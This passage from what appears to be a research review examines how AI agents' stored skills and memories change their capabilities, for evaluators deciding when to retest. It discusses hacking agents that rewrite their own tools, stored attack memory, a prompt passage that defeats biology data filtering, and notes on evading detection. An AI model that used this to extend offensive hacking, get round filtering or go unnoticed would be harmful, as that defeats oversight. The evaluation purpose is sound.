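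An item's relevance therefore depends on what it makes possible for a particular agent, and its wording is weak evidence of that. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. About 17 of the 32 functions in the agent's library mentioned creatures or combat, but 11 of those were existing gathering and movement routines to which the agent had added an option to defend itself. A keyword filter would put a wood-gathering routine with that option in the same class as a program written only for fighting.

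A program's score also depends on the target. If the target were Minecraft's final boss, the same combat program would deserve a higher score, because to reach the boss a player has to kill certain creatures for the materials they drop.

### What carries over from a game

Voyager and Odyssey show that stored code can help an agent that didn't write it. That finding doesn't depend on anything specific to Minecraft, but the sizes of the effects do.

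GPT-4 already knew Minecraft from its training. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, points out that this knowledge helped Voyager and that an agent making a real discovery would lack it. The 11 successes without the skill library suggest that the library mostly saved GPT-4 from working out again what it could work out anyway. A skill library might matter more in a field where the model's knowledge has gaps, provided the agent can get past them once.

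In Minecraft, the agent can also find out quickly and easily whether a program worked. Jiang and colleagues contrast Voyager's success with SkillsBench, where skills that models wrote for themselves helped in only one of five configurations, and they suggest that automatic checking explains much of the difference. By that reasoning, cyber offence resembles the game more than biology does. The agent finds out in seconds whether a script got into a practice server, while a laboratory step may take days to fail and leave the cause unclear.

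Mistakes barely set Voyager back, since it could retry a failed task from where it stood. When Huang and colleagues adapted Voyager to Crafter and removed those retries, no library size they tried clearly beat having no library. An attacker on a defended network may also get only one attempt before someone notices.

Lastly, Minecraft's prerequisites are public, but no one has a complete list of the steps between an agent's present abilities and a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. A classifier in those domains has to estimate which step is missing, which is harder when several harmless items together supply that step.

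## Experiments that vary how much an agent has stored

Voyager's experiments left open questions that matter for setting a size limit, such as whether an agent with 200 stored skills becomes more capable with 400. Several teams have since varied the size of the store directly, and their results range from steady gains to a collapse in performance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they added. Some kept the skills that the tasks required and added others that the tasks didn't need, so they measured how well an agent copes with clutter. Others added skills for new kinds of task, or let agents store their own past work, including its mistakes.

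### Adding skills the task does not need

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested only the step in which a model picks a skill. Li showed the model between 5 and 200 short synthetic skills, such as one for adding up a list of numbers, and asked it to name the one that fitted a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both already old when the paper came out in January 2026, chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills and about 20% of the time with 200.

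Li describes this as a phase transition, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then drops sharply. The curve that Li fitted to the results is gentler than that. It has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The fit gave $\kappa$ = 92 and $\gamma$ = 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and 84 and 1.56 for GPT-4o. With those values, accuracy is about 70% at 50 skills and a little under half at 100. Nothing in the curve suggests a natural place to set a limit.

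Similar skills seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li built a library of the same size from ten skills and ten similar ones, such as a skill for averages beside the one for sums, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. The main experiment drew from a pool with five skills in each of 40 categories, so its larger libraries also contained more near-duplicates. Li then grouped similar skills and had the model choose a group before choosing a skill. At 60 skills and above, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from 63% to 72%.

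Skill length made no clear difference to selection accuracy. Li put each skill's full instructions in the prompt, at roughly 30, 100 or 300 tokens, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. The number of skills mattered more than the amount of text, although Li notes that the instructions may have been too simple to make the choice harder.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, ran a more realistic version of the test with real skills and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the right one and choosing the rest at random. As in ordinary use, the agent at first saw only the skills' names and descriptions, and it could choose not to open any. Agents opened the right skill less often with 10 skills installed than with one, especially when built on weaker models. The results barely changed between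 10 and 30 skills.

In most of the failures, the agent opened no skill. It rarely opened the wrong one. Li's test didn't allow the model to choose nothing. An agent that opens no skill can still do whatever its model can do alone, so this kind of clutter mostly cancels the benefit of a library. Opening a skill and following it badly can be worse. Han and colleagues scored how well agents followed the right skill, from 0 to 1, and compared each run with the same model working without a library. Agents that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without skills.

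*Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested libraries of up to 2,000 skills and measured how well the agent did the task, not only which skill it picked. The team ran GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench, whose tasks include financial modelling and earthquake data analysis, and compared three ways of giving the agent its library. The first made every skill available. The second searched by embedding, much as Voyager does, and returned at most eight skills. The third, the team's own method, also returned at most eight, but it started with skills whose descriptions matched the task and then followed links in a graph to their prerequisites. The table gives the average score out of 100 over two runs per setting.

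| Method | 200 skills | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library | 32.5 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Embedding search | 21.2 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Graph search | 32.1 | 31.4 | 34.4 | 31.3 |

With the whole library available, the score dropped between 200 and 500 skills and then levelled off, while average token use per task rose from 1.9 million to 5.8 million. With graph search, the score stayed roughly flat. Removing the backward links lowered the score at 1,000 skills from 34.4 to 25.3, which was worse than using no graph. A skill that converts a file format may share no words with the task that depends on it.

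None of the three methods clearly improved when the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, but this design gave them little chance to, because nearly all of the added skills were irrelevant to the tasks. The 87 tasks in the team's retrieval analysis call for 195 different skills, and 34 of those were missing from every library tested. So the tasks called for at most 161 of the 2,000 skills, and the 200-skill library already held at least one of the right skills for 76 of the 87 tasks.

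### Changing how the same library reaches the model

Presenting the same skills in a different form can also make a library more or less useful. Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026), in *SKILLALIGN*, gave agents 1,000 skills in different forms and tested them on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling an apple and putting it on a countertop. An agent built on MiniMax M2.7 completed 47.9% of 140 chores with the full text of every skill (about 900,000 tokens) and 72.1% with a short structured summary of each (about 25,000 tokens in total). The 95% intervals, 40 to 56 and 64 to 79, don't overlap. Agents built on other models also did better with the summaries. GLM-5 went from 70.7% to 82.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had less room to improve, went from 88.6% to 93.6%.

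Ren and colleagues treat the full-text condition as a stress test, because the text may have been too long for some models to take in. Their scores for agents without skills are harder to use, because two of the three on SkillsBench are identical to the scores Liu and colleagues report for agents with the whole library. The comparison between forms doesn't depend on the scores for agents without skills.

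The effect of size also depended on whether the skills were given as full text or summaries. Ren and colleagues ran MiniMax M2.7 on ALFWorld with 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 skills. Performance with full text was competitive at the smaller sizes and then fell sharply. Performance with summaries held up better, rising slightly between 500 and 1,000 skills and falling at 2,000.

Retrieval can also change the direction of the effect. *CaSKG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another graph method, which checks links before using them. For each link it selects, the method asks a model whether one skill would suffer if the other were missing, replaced by an unrelated skill or moved to a later step. It then removes or weakens the links that do badly on these checks. The table shows the percentage of the 140 ALFWorld chores completed with CaSKG and with Graph-of-Skills.

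| Model and method | 200 skills | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, Graph-of-Skills | 50.0 | 45.0 | 63.6 | 54.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7, CaSKG | 57.1 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5, Graph-of-Skills | 76.4 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.5, CaSKG | 85.0 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 91.4 |

As the number of skills rose from 200 to 500, both models improved with CaSKG and got slightly worse with Graph-of-Skills. With 140 chores, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 6 points, so some of these changes are noise. The 19-point jump for MiniMax with Graph-of-Skills between 500 and 1,000 skills is probably not noise, and size alone doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, partly because in the MiniMax runs CaSKG checked 500 links at the three smaller sizes and 2,000 at the largest.

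Results vary even more between research teams. With MiniMax M2.7 and embedding search over 1,000 skills, Li and colleagues report 45.7% on ALFWorld, while Ren and colleagues report 73.6% with the retrieved skills shown in full. This 28-point gap is larger than any gap between library sizes in the table, so the software around an agent can change its score a lot even when the model and number of skills are the same.

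### Adding skills for new kinds of task

*Resource2Skill* (Fan, Di and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger libraries help. Fan and colleagues extracted skills from tutorial videos, code repositories and articles, and gave them to agents that produce slides, spreadsheets, web pages, 3D scenes and music. A vision or audio model graded the results. When the researchers enlarged the library step by step for an agent built on GPT-5.4, scores rose in every domain. The first 200 skills brought most of the gain, which ranged between 3.1 points in music production and 14.2 in spreadsheets. Going from 400 skills to the complete library (996 skills for slides) added at most 0.8 points.

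Those gains also depended on how skills were retrieved. With the full library, agents averaged 68.9 across five of the domains when a keyword search produced a shortlist and a language model chose from it. They averaged 60.0 with embedding search and 58.0 with skills picked at random. Agents with no skills averaged 57.3, so a library of hundreds of skills barely helped when the agent received the wrong ones.

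The flattening near 200 skills also reflects how Fan and colleagues built the smaller libraries. They balanced each one across categories, so 200 skills already covered most of the common operations. An agent that learns from its own work doesn't balance its skills this way. If it worked in an accounts department, its first 200 skills might all be for spreadsheets, and the next ten could help more than the previous hundred.

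Fan and colleagues came close to testing this in another experiment. They started with a library of 891 skills and let the system find and add up to 100 new ones when the existing skills were inadequate. The average score rose by 0.7 points on the standard tasks, from 65.4 to 66.1, and by 21.6 points on tasks that required abilities missing from the original library, from 41.2 to 62.8. The increase in the number of skills was the same in both cases. The researchers chose the second set of tasks because the original library didn't cover them, which accounts for part of the difference. The result is still relevant to reassessment, because evaluators want to know whether an agent has acquired an ability it lacked.

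The gain also depends on what the model already knows. For GPT-5.4, Fan and colleagues' full library raised the score from 73.2 to 77.3 in music production and from 29.1 to 67.3 in scene building with the game engine Unreal. Without skills, agents often failed to assemble even a minimal Unreal scene, and runs with no usable result scored zero. In SkillsBench, human-curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points on average, but the gains ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering, which models know well, to 51.9 in healthcare.

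### Storing everything or storing what worked

A further problem for agents that save their own experience is that some of it is wrong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, built mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies types of attack from network traffic. Each starts with 100 or 180 stored examples of past tasks and retrieves one to four similar ones for each new task.

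The researchers compared several rules for what an agent saves. It could save nothing new, everything, only what a language model approved, or only work that matched the correct answer. In a variant of the last rule, the system also deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. The table gives each agent's score, with the final number of stored records in brackets.

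| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Save everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Save what a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Save only correct work | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Save only correct work, then prune | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

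All three agents scored lowest with their largest stores. In driving, the agent that saved approved work and the one that saved only correct work stored almost the same number of records, 1,161 and 1,178, but their scores differed by 14 points. In hospital records, an agent with 248 well-chosen examples scored more than three times as high as one with 2,411.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to imitation. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar answer. If the stored answer was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and saves it, which makes the mistake more likely the next time. To check this, the researchers reran the driving agent with the true path in place of each retrieved answer. The agent did better immediately, and for the version that saved everything, the gap between the two runs kept widening as it worked through more tasks.

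Outside experiments, an agent rarely has the correct answer to compare with its own, so many deployed stores probably resemble the middle row of the table more than the bottom one. The exceptions are settings such as Minecraft and cyber offence, where the environment quickly shows whether an attempt succeeded.

### What a count can tell evaluators

If an agent has saved or edited nothing since its last assessment, its store cannot have given it a new ability, although other changes to the system could have. Growth in the number of stored items is more informative for a small store than a large one, at least when somebody has checked the contents, because the first few hundred skills brought most of the gain in Fan and colleagues' experiment. An operator might therefore retest whenever a store doubles rather than after a fixed number of additions. But that rule would have missed the new skills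 that raised scores by 21.6 points, because they enlarged the library by at most 11%.

Growth can also be a sign of varied work. Memento-Skills (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a system that starts with five basic skills and writes more as it works. It had 41 skills after GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 235 after Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions span a wide range of academic subjects. More practice also produces more skills, so the comparison doesn't show whether the variety or the amount of work caused the difference. Still, unusually fast growth is a simple reason to check what the agent has been doing.

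A poor score from an agent with a large store is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because the ability may be in files that the agent fails to find or can't read efficiently. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 scored 24 points higher when it received the same thousand skills as summaries. An ordinary software update could produce a similar gain in a deployed agent without setting off either trigger, so operators should probably also retest when the search method or the way skills are displayed changes. The retest should include runs with the full text of the relevant skills in the agent's instructions from the start, because Han and colleagues found that agents used the right skill more often in that setup.

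None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability. The agents did chores, made spreadsheets, planned routes and answered questions about records. The task closest to a hazardous domain was identifying attacks in network traffic, which is defensive work, and that agent's score changed little with the amount it had stored.

Most of the results are also averages over many tasks, while a dangerous-capability test often depends on whether an agent can complete one difficult operation. An agent's average over 140 chores would rise by less than one point if it learned to do one chore it had always failed. If a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure depends on one missing step, a flat curve on ordinary tasks gives little reason to think that a growing store is harmless.

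## Experiments that add attack procedures or hazardous facts

Experiments on household chores and spreadsheets don't show whether a stored item can make an agent better at something dangerous. A few other experiments test this more directly. Several teams gave hacking agents written guidance, memories of earlier attacks, or the freedom to rewrite their own tools. Another team kept biology facts out of a model's training and then supplied them in the prompt. The results can help decide which additions should get a high score under a content trigger.

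Most of the hacking experiments use capture-the-flag challenges. These are security puzzles in which a secret string, the flag, is hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or website. An agent solves a challenge by submitting the right string, so scoring needs no judgement.

### Four amounts of hacking guidance

In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The agent attempted 15 challenges three times each under four conditions, which differed only in the written guidance given at the start of each run. The smallest version of the guidance described only the tools. A second added lessons from earlier debugging sessions, and a third added attack templates sorted by type of vulnerability. The fullest contained both, plus files explaining how to find things in the guidance.

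| Guidance | Tokens | Runs solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| With lessons | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| With templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Everything | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

Each increase in guidance came with a higher score and a shorter time, which is the pattern a size trigger relies on. But the top and bottom rows differ by only four runs. The 95% interval for that difference is −6.8 to +24.6 points, so guidance may have lowered the score slightly or raised it by more than the 16-point average gain on SkillsBench. If guidance made no difference, a trend this strong would still appear about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points would require about 285 runs per condition, and this study had 45.

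Chacko and colleagues call this a negative result, but they claim only that any effect was too small to detect in 180 runs. Unlike an agent with an ordinary skill library, theirs received all the guidance at once instead of opening files as needed.

The results were different for one type of challenge, which the agent failed in all three runs with tool descriptions only, solved in two of three with the templates, and solved in one of three with everything. In that last condition, the extra lessons led the agent to an analysis method that had worked elsewhere but didn't suit this problem. Three runs per condition are too few to prove much, but the failure resembles what Xiong and colleagues saw when agents imitated their own stored mistakes.

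### Fast feedback or an easy test

Chacko and colleagues think the guidance added little because the agent could already learn what it needed from its tools, which returned structured, consistent answers within seconds. The agent could see and correct a mistake almost at once, so a manual would only have given it the same information a little earlier. In healthcare, where SkillsBench found the largest gains, mistakes may produce no clear signal for a long time.

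The explanation leads to predictions that nobody has tested. Guidance should help more when the same tools return messy raw text, and on tasks where the agent learns late whether it succeeded. Within a single set of tasks, guidance should help most when it contains something the environment can't reveal, such as the conventions of a field.

Chacko and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the challenges were too easy. With almost no guidance, the agent solved the challenge in 78% of its runs, leaving ten failures, and the fullest guidance fixed four of them. On harder challenges, the same guidance might have had a visible effect.

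*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a system, built mostly at Google, in which a group of agents look for software vulnerabilities and try to exploit them in an isolated environment. The agents share a long-term memory with three layers: patterns that indicate a vulnerability, general strategies, and specific commands and scripts. It starts with a small set of items drawn from security databases and human experts, and grows as the agents work. The researchers removed one component at a time from a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of exploitation tasks the system solved on three benchmarks.

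| Version | Cybench | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 59.1 | 60.0 | 31.5 |
| Without security documents | 55.2 | 52.5 | 30.2 |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0 | 40.0 | 22.6 |
| Without running its attacks | 17.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 |

Feedback mattered most. Scores collapsed when an agent couldn't run its attacks, because it couldn't tell which ones worked. But memory added between 9 and 20 points for agents that did get feedback, so feedback doesn't fully replace stored knowledge. The tests also left plenty of room for improvement, which favours the view that the 15 challenges in the earlier study were too easy. This result doesn't settle the matter, because Co-RedTeam's tools return raw output that another agent has to interpret, and Chacko and colleagues would expect memory to help more in that setting.

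The BountyBench difference is less certain than it looks. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 tasks, so the agent succeeded on about eight fewer without the memory. The standard error of the difference is about 11 points.

Removing the security documents reduced performance less than removing the memory did on every benchmark. The documents are distilled from widely used public standards that list common kinds of software flaw, and the model had probably learned much of that material in training. Its training did not include the commands that had worked or failed in the system's own earlier attacks.

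He and colleagues also ran four versions through the CyberGym tasks in sequence: one with no memory, one with a fixed set of expert items, one that started empty and wrote its own, and one that started with the expert items and added to them. The fixed memory helped early on, but the versions with fixed memory and no memory soon levelled off. The two with growing memories kept improving, and the one that started empty gradually closed the gap with the other. Easier tasks late in the sequence can't explain the difference, because all four versions ran on the same benchmark. An agent can write attack knowledge that helps it with later targets, at least on this benchmark and with this model.

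### Agents that rewrite their own tools

A stored procedure is one of several things that can change between tests. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that built Resource2Skill) let hacking agents rewrite most of the software around the model. After a failed attempt, a model summarises the log, diagnoses what went wrong and scores how far the agent got. It then writes several new versions of the agent, and the next round builds on those that make the most progress. The system makes at most 16 attempts at each target.

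Each new version can differ in four parts: the system prompt, which sets the agent's overall strategy; instructions for using the command line reliably; code that filters the output the agent sees; and a skill library in Anthropic's format.

For comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the unchanged agent 16 separate attempts at each target and counted the target as solved if any attempt worked. They also tested ACE, in which an agent maintains a shared playbook of written advice as it moves from target to target. The tests covered university hacking competitions (NYU-CTF), 33 simulated break-ins (AutoPenBench) and 40 real vulnerabilities (CVE-Bench), with and without a description of the flaw. The table shows the percentage of targets solved, averaged over four models.

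| Benchmark | Unchanged, 4 tries | Unchanged, 16 tries | Shared playbook, 4 tries | CyberEvolver, up to 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-CTF | 25 | 26 | 25 | 38 |
| AutoPenBench | 44 | 45 | 39 | 66 |
| CVE-Bench, no description | 17 | 17 | 16 | 31 |
| CVE-Bench, with description | 27 | 31 | 25 | 38 |

CyberEvolver beat 16 tries of the unchanged agent for every combination of model and benchmark, by an average of 13.6 points, and used 17.5% fewer tokens.

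The unchanged agent's scores barely moved between four tries and 16, which shows that its failures were not bad luck. With the model Kimi-K2.5, it solved 30.4% of the NYU-CTF challenges in one try, on average. If every challenge had offered the same chance on every try, 16 tries would have solved nearly all of them:

$$1 - (1 - 0.304)^{16} \approx 0.997.$$

The actual figure was 39.6%. The agent could solve some challenges but almost never solved others, however often it tried. CyberEvolver solved some of the challenges in the second group, including a competition problem that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved. The original agent spent its whole attempt at that problem on a dead end, while a version from the third round solved it in 18 steps.

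This is strong evidence that changing the software around a model can raise its hacking ability, but weaker evidence about skill libraries. All four parts could change at once, so the 13.6 points can't be credited to any one of them. The changes were also made for one target at a time. Fan and colleagues did not study whether an agent that had rewritten itself to solve one challenge did better on the next, because existing benchmarks group their tasks too coarsely to show it. These results are more concerning for an operator whose agent attacks the same practice network every week than for one whose agent sees a new target each time.

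#### The shared playbook

ACE is closer to an ordinary memory store, since its playbook holds written advice that the agent carries across targets. Fan and colleagues compared ACE's score after four tries with the unchanged agent's score after 16, and ACE scored 3.4 points lower on average. When both get four tries, which is a fairer comparison, the average gap shrinks to 1.9 points, and ACE does better in six of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in nine and the same in one.

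The individual results vary widely. On AutoPenBench, the playbook lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by 14.8 points and raised Qwen3's by 13.5, each a change of about five of the 33 tasks. Qwen3 had the lowest score without the playbook, so it may have had the most room to improve, but the weaker models didn't consistently gain on the other benchmarks.

Fan and colleagues also ran ACE with a separate playbook for each target, using Kimi-K2.5 and 16 rounds. This version solved 43.2% of NYU-CTF, 54.5% of AutoPenBench and 27.5% of CVE-Bench without descriptions. The unchanged agent, with 16 tries, solved 39.6%, 60.6% and 20.0%. Advice written for one target therefore helped on NYU-CTF and CVE-Bench, though much less than CyberEvolver did, and AutoPenBench results were worse. Executable code may explain part of CyberEvolver's advantage, but that system also diagnosed its failures and explored several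 versions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

#### Improvements that transfer

The best evidence on transfer to new challenges comes from an older and weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on this model and split 90 challenges from a high-school hacking competition into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

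In one experiment, the model repeatedly rewrote the agent's workflow, guided by its scores on the practice challenges. The best workflows also raised the single-try success rate on the test challenges, although results were noisy between rewrites. In another, the team trained the model on 33 of its own successful practice runs, and it improved on the test challenges too. Too much of this training narrowed the range of solutions the model tried, so it succeeded somewhat less over repeated attempts.

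Wei and colleagues also tried methods that an attacker would use during the attack: more attempts, more steps per attempt, and a prompt that the model revises after each failure. With eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, the success rate rose by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%. Part of that gain comes from allowing several attempts, since the baseline allows only one. Revising the prompt worked best.

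Some targets don't allow retries. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a company may block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues found that an attacker in that position gains less from a small computing budget, because the remaining methods require preparation. A stored procedure is a form of preparation, so it could matter more against a defended network than in a practice challenge where the agent can start over, although none of these experiments compares the two directly.

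### Facts that a model never learned

The closest experiment on stored facts is in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that might teach the models about biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8 or 9% of the text. For comparison, they trained another model of the same design on the unfiltered text.

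The filtered models scored much lower on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, including further training on 305 million tokens of it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what happened when the prompt supplied the missing facts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. An expert should know the answer to each question, while a nonexpert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the model being tested only the question, and the open-book version added a passage containing the answer.

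The filter had held up against 305 million tokens of retraining, but it gave no protection when the models were given one short passage. With that passage, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered one did.

The open-book condition resembles adding a hazardous fact to a memory store, because both give the model text without changing its weights. The closed-book condition serves as the empty-store control. The passage almost certainly supplied knowledge the model lacked, because the researchers had removed the relevant documents from its training data. In a test on a commercial agent, nobody can be sure whether the model already knew the stored fact.

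However, the test measures reading comprehension, which is narrower than a dangerous capability. Answering a question that a nonexpert could answer from the abstract doesn't show that the model could plan laboratory work or notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Every passage also contained the answer, whereas an agent with thousands of notes has to find the right note. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. On the public benchmark that the team used elsewhere, always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

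O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that a model adds little by looking something up with a search tool that a person could use without it. By the same reasoning, a stored copy of a public web page probably adds little to an agent that can browse the web. A stored fact would matter more if the agent couldn't find it elsewhere, such as an unpublished result or a correction that a user worked out in the laboratory, but no experiment has tested that case.

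One safeguard, circuit breaking, did block the open-book route. It is further training that scrambles how a model processes a chosen subject, and it made the models bad at answering even with the passage in the prompt. It failed when the team also retrained the models on biology text. An operator who relies on this kind of safeguard would want to retest it with hazardous material in the agent's store, since a test with an empty store wouldn't show whether the safeguard stops the agent from using what it retrieves.

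#### Work since *Deep Ignorance*

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that confines unwanted knowledge to certain weights, which the developer can then remove. The researchers expect that the resulting models can still use dangerous information in the prompt, as filtered models can, but they didn't test this. Most of the 2026 follow-ups restore the missing material through training instead of the prompt.

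Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered virus proteins out of the training data for models that predict properties of proteins. The filtered models did worse on virus proteins and about the same on others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 for the largest model. An agent could similarly recover a missing ability by acquiring an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

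Suppressing knowledge during training can make it harder to recover. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with a billion weights. The model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model trained with data filtering alone. They measured resistance to retraining, which is a different way to restore knowledge from adding a note to the prompt.

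*Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, directly compares the effects of content and volume. The researchers trained one of O'Brien's filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly of the missing biology text. They estimated how much each token had helped on a biosecurity test, then retrained the model without the most helpful 10%. This raised the model's error measure on the test by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from removing a random 10%. Some gap was guaranteed because the researchers chose the tokens using the test itself, and an operator has no such ranking for an agent's notes. Even so, the size of the gap is evidence against treating all tokens as equal.

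### When the model already has the ability

A stored skill or memory can only add what the model lacks, and the strongest models lack less every few months. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that its designers had secured, with no planted route for an attacker. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded 12 out of 12 times.

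The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no defenders responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. An operator would still learn almost nothing from rerunning the test on Astra with an agent's stored attack notes loaded, because Astra already scored 100%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved the network, so if stored help matters on that test, it would matter for a model like Sol. An agent built on Sol might gain from Astra's notes, as AutoGPT did from Voyager's library, but the institute did not test this.

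Better software around a weaker AI model can sometimes close the gap with a stronger one. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that only one of the 18, Claude Mythos, finished a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had them break into a live network. Cheap software built around the weaker models then closed the gap. Results from He et al. also suggest this. Their complete system on Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.1% of Cybench, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro solved 47.8% in a plainer agent.

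The security evaluator Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded every time on its individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On tasks about evading detection it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never succeeded against fully hardened targets. A scorer reading the store of an Astra-based agent should therefore give little weight to routine exploit scripts and much more to notes on how an attack went unnoticed. Because the same notes would deserve different scores on different models, an operator who switches an agent to a new model should score the whole store again.

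### Five questions to ask about an addition

These experiments suggest five questions that a scorer could ask about a new item. Each has a test that an operator could run.

| Question | How to check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does it supply something the model lacks? | Give the model the same task without the item, with many tries | Direct for facts (O'Brien and colleagues), indirect for procedures (He and colleagues) |
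| Would the environment fail to teach it? | See whether extra tries close the gap | Mostly inference: Chacko and colleagues' explanation is untested |
| Has anyone checked that it works? | Run it on a practice target | Good outside hazard domains, one small case in hacking |
| Does it apply to many targets? | Test it on targets the agent hasn't seen | Mixed: gains for Wei and for He, about neutral for ACE |
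| Does it unlock a blocked step? | Score each step of a long task separately | Mostly inference, with one example from CyberEvolver |

The first question has the best support, but it is hard to answer because a model's responses may not reveal everything it has learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and that researchers could get basic French out of one by prompting it. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, while sixteen failed tries are much stronger evidence.

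The second question follows from Chacko and colleagues' account of fast feedback. Co-RedTeam's results suggest that fast feedback doesn't make memory useless, because memory helped agents that could run their attacks and see the results. It is still plausible that a stored item mainly saves time when the environment would teach the same thing in minutes. That can matter when an attacker gets only one attempt, because the lesson would otherwise come too late to use.

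The strongest evidence on the third question comes from Xiong and colleagues' agents for hospital records and driving, which did best when they saved only work that matched the correct answer. Co-RedTeam's memory also keeps failures, but it labels them as failures and records the fix. A note that an approach doesn't work can be as useful as a working script, provided the two can be told apart.

For the fourth question, how widely an item applies affects how much harm it could enable more than it affects whether the item works at all. A script for one company's network could still seriously damage that company. Results differ on how often hacking knowledge transfers, but the experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of stored material, so the results may not conflict.

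The last question comes from the argument about multiplied probabilities in Minecraft. CyberEvolver fits that argument well, since repeated tries gave flat results and many challenges stayed out of reach until something about the agent changed. But nobody has taken a long attack, found the step at which an agent fails, and added a single stored item that supplies only that step. That experiment would be inexpensive to run in a practice network, and it would test the main assumption behind a content trigger.

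A no to the first or third question probably outweighs everything else. An item that the model already knows, or that doesn't work, adds almost nothing however many targets it covers. The questions can change a score considerably, as agent B, the hypothetical network tester, shows:

- The checklist for identifying a server's programs scored 0.5, but the model almost certainly knows its contents, and the tools reveal the rest in seconds. It should score close to zero.
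- The account of how a later attempt avoided an alarm scored 0.6. An attacker learns such a thing only by getting caught, so it could deserve more, unless it applies to just one company's alarm.
- The exploit script scored 0.7. If the empty-store control writes an equally good one within a few tries, the score should drop to around 0.1.

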